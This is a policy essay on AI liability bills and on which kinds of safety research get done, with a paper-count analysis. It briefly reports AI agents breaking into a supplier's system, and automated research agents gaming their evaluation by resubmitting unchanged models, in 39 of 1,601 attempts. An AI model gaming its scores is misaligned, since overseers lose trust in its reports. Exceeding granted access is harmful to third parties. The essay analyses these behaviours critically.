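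The two positions are compatible if developers are responsible for what their agents do unprompted and criminals are responsible for misuse, which is roughly the line the English legal statement draws. Many cases fall between the two, such as when a retailer gives an agent an ordinary task and far too much access, and the agent breaks into a supplier's system to finish it. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who says it is unsettled whether the AI company is responsible or the user shares responsibility for the instructions. Lior told Axios that the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for the companies that host and deploy their models.

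Existing law may also impose less liability than Bessent implies. The federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own. Weil, now at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something criminal by human standards "and yet no one could be liable under current law". But Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. He still asked Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which suggests that he would rather not wait for the courts to apply those principles.

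The White House has been making rules without a statute. On 29 September it had AI executives sign a set of safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force told companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm, or face consequences. Companies can't tell from this what counts as an incident or what the penalty would be. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, however, do set a deadline for reporting incidents.

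Even Trump's allies in Congress have drafted broader duties. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

### What supporters and opponents stand to gain

AI companies disagree about what the rules should be. In April 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI has the most to gain from a shield because so many people use its models, while Anthropic markets itself partly on safety and probably loses less than its rivals when standards rise. OpenAI responded to Hawley's hearing,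 which Sam Altman declined to attend, by saying it wants federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", without committing to a particular bill.

Three advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, wrote the model bill behind A5607. They speak for people who get hurt, and they don't have to run a chatbot under the duty they drafted. Users would also bear some of the burden, through higher prices and more refusals. Linda Lipsen, who heads the trial lawyers' association, supports the AI LEAD Act in a statement collected in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Her members would earn fees from the new claims, and the Act lets claimants recover those fees from defendants. More surprisingly, part of the Act comes from a model act of the American Legislative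 Exchange Council, a conservative group with close ties to business, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. That may help explain why the Act is so lenient toward deployers, most of which are ordinary companies.

Sceptics object to liability for different reasons. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), from a libertarian magazine that opposes most regulation, argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. AI Frontiers raises a narrower concern, that judges without technical expertise could make decisions that shape the technology before society has settled what it expects of AI. This is a good argument against the White House's proposal to leave everything to the courts. It is less persuasive against statutes, because legislators can amend them, as Colorado did when it rewrote its law before it took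 effect.

### Which drafts reach competition

Durbin and Hawley present the AI LEAD Act partly as an answer to the race between companies. Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) says the Act will encourage safe design "rather than rushing AI systems to market". Liability can do this only if it also binds competitors. The Act is well drafted in this respect, because it would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits, and would bar them from deploying their systems there until they do. But damages alone may not deter a company that gains enough from releasing first. The CLAIM Act and the Hawley–Murphy bill may also fail to deter such a company, unless executives fear prison more than damages.

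A5607 also regulates business practices through provisions unrelated to injuries. It would restrict the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling, ban their sale, and generally require companies to delete them after two years. If a company can't turn long conversations into advertising revenue, it has less reason to build a chatbot that prolongs them. This is the clearest attempt in any of these drafts to remove a motive for harm instead of making companies pay for the harm afterward. The RISE Act mostly leaves incentives unchanged, though its disclosures might let developers compete on reliability.

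Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act treats too little competition as the problem. He introduced it on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the break-in (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Warner's summary (2026) describes a federal registry of trusted agents, technical standards that would open online services to them, and a duty for agents to act in the user's best interest. Users could then leave an agent that manipulated them. More competition would also put more companies in the race, which makes disaster more likely in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

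The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted help coordinating a slowdown, and some companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law. Hawley rejected an exemption at the September hearing, saying, by LaCasse's account, "No, to them colluding any further." His suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to agree on delaying a release may be tempted to agree on prices too. But he wants to punish developers for rushing while keeping a legal obstacle to the agreements that might let them stop. An exemption limited to safety, with a regulator present at the talks, would answer most of his objection, but he has not proposed one.

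Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, suggested a more direct remedy at the same hearing. Developers would have to disclose how they divide their computing power between safety research and building more capable models, and might also have to put less of it into AI that improves itself. Such a limit would bind every American laboratory at once, without their having to negotiate an agreement. Two of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, were more concerned about falling behind China. Kokotajlo thinks slowing the American laboratories would slow the Chinese ones too.

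## How each view directs research and alignment work

A limit like Kokotajlo's would affect how much computing power developers give to safety research, but not what the researchers study. Supporters of the model view would look for bad dispositions and train them out. Supporters of the deployer view would find it more useful to observe how hospitals and banks use AI, which requires staff and permissions more than computing power. Supporters of the market view would study the institutions and incentives that determine what companies build. If these views guide research, published work should show which has had the most influence.

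### What safety researchers publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an AI model, Strauss and colleagues identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. Most of the companies' papers were on alignment or testing, and both categories grew quickly. The companies paid less attention to bias over time, and in every year they published little about risks that arise after release.

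Researchers can test a system after its release as well as before, so Strauss and colleagues had two AI models sort the testing papers again. Only about 15 to 35 per cent dealt substantively with systems in use, and the share differed little between companies and universities. However, the AI models couldn't classify many of the papers.

Strauss and colleagues' best-known finding is that only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers address high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Those are shares of all papers on generative AI, many of which have nothing to do with safety; among safety papers, the figures imply a share of roughly one in six. The count also relied on keywords. The medical ones included "hospital" and "clinician", so a study that mentioned only doctors and patients might not have counted. Even so, they found strikingly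 few papers on how AI influences behaviour: six from companies and 16 from universities, after dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. None covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, which are central to the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts evaluations, the tests and studies that researchers use to measure harm, into three layers. For misinformation, a capability evaluation measures how often a model makes false statements, a human interaction evaluation measures whether people believe them, and a systemic evaluation looks for effects such as a loss of trust in the news. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6 per cent of the evaluations the team had found by October 2023 concerned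 capability, 9.1 per cent human interaction and 5.3 per cent systemic impact. The first two layers correspond roughly to the model and deployer views. The third doesn't correspond to the market view, because it covers AI's effects on society rather than the incentives that lead companies to build harmful AI.

The newest count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), is much larger. It used AI models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total over that period, overtaking papers on AI ethics. The table shows the kinds of evidence and methods used in safety and ethics papers. A paper could use more than one.

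| Evidence or method | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Part of the difference comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined safety as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put most harms to people and groups under ethics. A study of how a clinic uses its software would therefore probably count as ethics. But fewer than one in 20 ethics papers drew on a deployed system either, so such research is rare in both categories. These counts all end before 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published their long accounts of what their agents had done.

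### Ten failures that a computer can score

On the model view, researchers should list the ways a model can go wrong, build tests for each and train the model until its scores improve. AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and social bias, in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and post the result for the other agents to build on.

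The agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five tests of each failure. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement the agent had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (best possible score − original score).

For example, if training raised a model's honesty from 40 to 70 per cent, the result would be 0.5. The researchers then took the geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of the three results multiplied together. Results of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an overall score of 0, so an agent couldn't do well by neglecting one test. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one test of each failure hidden from the agents.

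On the hidden tests, the agents' leading method improved on the original model for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65 per cent on an audit covering all ten failures, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

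These improvements are partial. In some tests on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. They also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

A bigger limitation is that the agents need a test to work on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no test because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Nobody had been tracking Mythos 5's biased reasoning, for example. Other parts of alignment research are hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents could produce convincing research with mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving a developer wrongly confident that its model is safe.

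### Research where people use the system

The deployer view calls for studies of AI systems in the places that use them. For example, a health service could test whether red marks beside doubtful doses protect patients by adding the marks to a random half of its notes. It would then count the wrong doses that reach patients in each half. This would test the model, the marks and the nurse together. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes standards for this kind of trial, which measures how AI affects what people do.

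Such trials are slow when the harm is rare. If one unmarked note in 1,000 leads to a wrong dose and the marks halve that rate, the trial needs about 47,000 notes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A clinic that writes 100 notes a day would take nearly four years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Ten such clinics could finish in about five months. But a nurse who gets used to the marks may read the unmarked notes less carefully, which would exaggerate the benefit. The health service could avoid this by assigning each clinic to a single group, though it would then need more notes.

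Testing the finished product is a cheaper option. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that a model's output depends on features of its set-up, including whether it has access to web search. A deployer that relies on the developer's tests of the bare model may therefore be relying on tests of a system it doesn't use.

Researchers can also study failures after they happen, as Allmendinger and colleagues did with incident databases, but those databases contain only what people noticed and reported. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies share privacy-protected logs from high-risk systems. Academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. The proposal is modeled on the American rule that banks must report suspicious transactions, which protects banks from lawsuits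 over honest reports and punishes them for failing to file. Logs would also show how often a system works without trouble.

### Changing institutions along with models

A well-supervised model that did exactly what its owner wanted could still do harm if the owner profited from the harm. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes aligning both institutions and AI systems with what people value, at the same time. In its example, someone joins a social network to feel close to other people. The recommendation system measures her engagement, the company counts her as a daily active user, and investors see quarterly revenue, which doesn't show whether she feels closer to anyone.

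Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on treating people's choices as a record of what they value. Someone who puts work before family makes the same choices whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others, and a person who can't stop scrolling looks like one who enjoys it. The user ratings that made GPT-4o flatter people had a similar defect, as did the simulated votes in *Moloch's Bargain*. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that record why people want things and separate lasting values from impulses. An assistant using one might learn that a user who asks about health wants energy and joy, not the longest possible life. They apply the idea to five areas, including negotiation, markets and regulation, but describe such models as "still mostly theoretical".

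The project's weak point is that a company may understand its users' values perfectly and have no reason to act on them. A platform could discover that most of its users regret the hours they spend scrolling, but change nothing because advertisers pay for those hours. The project's success therefore depends more on its proposals for markets and regulation than on better descriptions of what people value.

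*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger danger. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need them as workers, consumers and taxpayers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI takes over most work, companies that keep people in charge will lose to those that don't, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, so the paper concludes that aligning individual systems is not enough.

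Kulveit and colleagues call for research on measuring how much influence people have lost, on protecting what remains and on how large numbers of AI systems behave together. Some of this measurement is already possible, since economists track labour's share of income and a sustained fall would be an early warning. Stopping the loss of influence is much harder, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The scenarios also assume that voters will fail to protect their position while they still have power. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which is plausible but not inevitable.

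### Why model-level problems attract the work

Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because public tests for them already existed. Their agents could try a new method about every half hour, whereas the clinic trial would take several months to produce one answer. Nobody can run an economy twice to see what difference a policy made. A company that pays for research on its model can apply the results itself by retraining the model, but it can't make hospitals hire more nurses or make its rivals slow down.

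Access also affects what researchers evaluate. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) extended the DeepMind count to more than 200 evaluations and again found that most covered only the model. They point out that AI researchers are used to automated tests, and that outsiders can often query a company's model over the internet but can't see its training data or filters.

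Yet companies also neglect some things that are easy to measure. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers had published with their models, from 0 for no information on a subject to 3 for a detailed evaluation. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the same quarter of 2025, although measuring electricity use had not become harder. One employee of a developer told the researchers that companies report nothing because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

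Reuel and colleagues interviewed only ten people, and a drop in reporting doesn't prove that companies stopped measuring. But the pattern suggests that even easy measurements get reported only when someone with money wants the results published. Offensive output gets more attention than most subjects because it is fairly easy to test for and embarrasses the companies that buy the model. Regulation may be the only way to make companies report what they find about harms that don't embarrass their customers.

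### The dispute over what counts as safety

Silva and Oduro argue that the field has defined safety so narrowly that it leaves out harms people already suffer. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities.

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that some of this again follows from the definitions, but their best evidence doesn't depend on those definitions. In several papers, researchers found that toxicity filters or alignment training harm members of racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English, and they presented these findings as ethics. A safety measure that harms the people it should protect is a safety problem on any of the three views. Such harm is also specific enough to measure. Chen and colleagues included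 social bias among their ten failures and had tests for it.

The label has practical effects because developers' safety frameworks use a similar definition. Most set thresholds for hacking, loss of control and help with weapons, but not for discrimination. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions, at the chipmaker NVIDIA and the developer Cohere. Other companies could learn that their models discriminate on a large scale, and their frameworks would not require them to respond.

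Defenders of the narrower agenda reply that it focuses on problems researchers can solve and on those that could do the most damage. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has said that AI replacing humans as the dominant intelligence is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. If he is right, even a small reduction in that risk could be worth more than a large reduction in bias.

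The argument that safety research matters because human survival is at stake justifies less of the existing research than its supporters may think. Silva and Oduro classified only 28 safety papers as work on biological risks, dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, or the control of untrusted models. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers concerned interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), red teaming or alignment training. A paper that makes a chatbot slightly harder to jailbreak needs a better justification than the risk to human survival. Some of the other work may help to prevent a catastrophe by revealing, for example, that a model is deceiving its developer. Companies also publish many of their tests for dangerous capabilities outside academic conferences.

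High stakes aren't a reason to prefer the model view, either. Kulveit and colleagues also predict a catastrophe, one that perfectly obedient models could cause. The case for putting model-level research first therefore depends mostly on tractability. Tractability is a good reason to do that research, but it doesn't show that the remaining risks are small, since nobody has studied them as closely.

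### Whether the view causes the research

Strauss and colleagues think that commercial incentives and a philosophy focused on existential risk have both shaped the companies' research. That philosophy, they write, treats the model itself as the source of risk. If they are right, people's views about where risk comes from affect what they study, but they counted papers and didn't ask the researchers what they believed. Someone who thinks competition causes most AI harm may still work on interpretability because a laboratory offered to pay for it.

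Comparing companies with universities doesn't show whether companies avoid studying high-risk uses to protect their products. If that were their only reason, university researchers should study those uses far more, yet the shares were 6 and 4 per cent. But universities have their own reasons to concentrate on models. They rarely have access to records of how people use AI, and they may follow the companies' lead, since other researchers cite company papers about three and a half times as often. Companies have those records but may not share what they learn. Only Anthropic could have searched 481 million of its own transcripts, and it could have done so without telling anyone.

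The work people do may also shape which view they hold. An engineer who spends ten years correcting models will have seen hundreds of harms that better training could prevent, but very few that better staffing could prevent.

An experiment could separate some of these explanations. A group of AI companies could ask research teams that apply for deployment logs what they think causes most AI harm, then give the logs to teams chosen at random. If the teams that received logs began studying deployment regardless of their answers, a lack of data had probably kept them from doing so before. If only the teams that already blamed deployers did so, beliefs would look more important. But all the applicants would have wanted the logs, so the experiment would reveal little about researchers who had never thought of asking for them.
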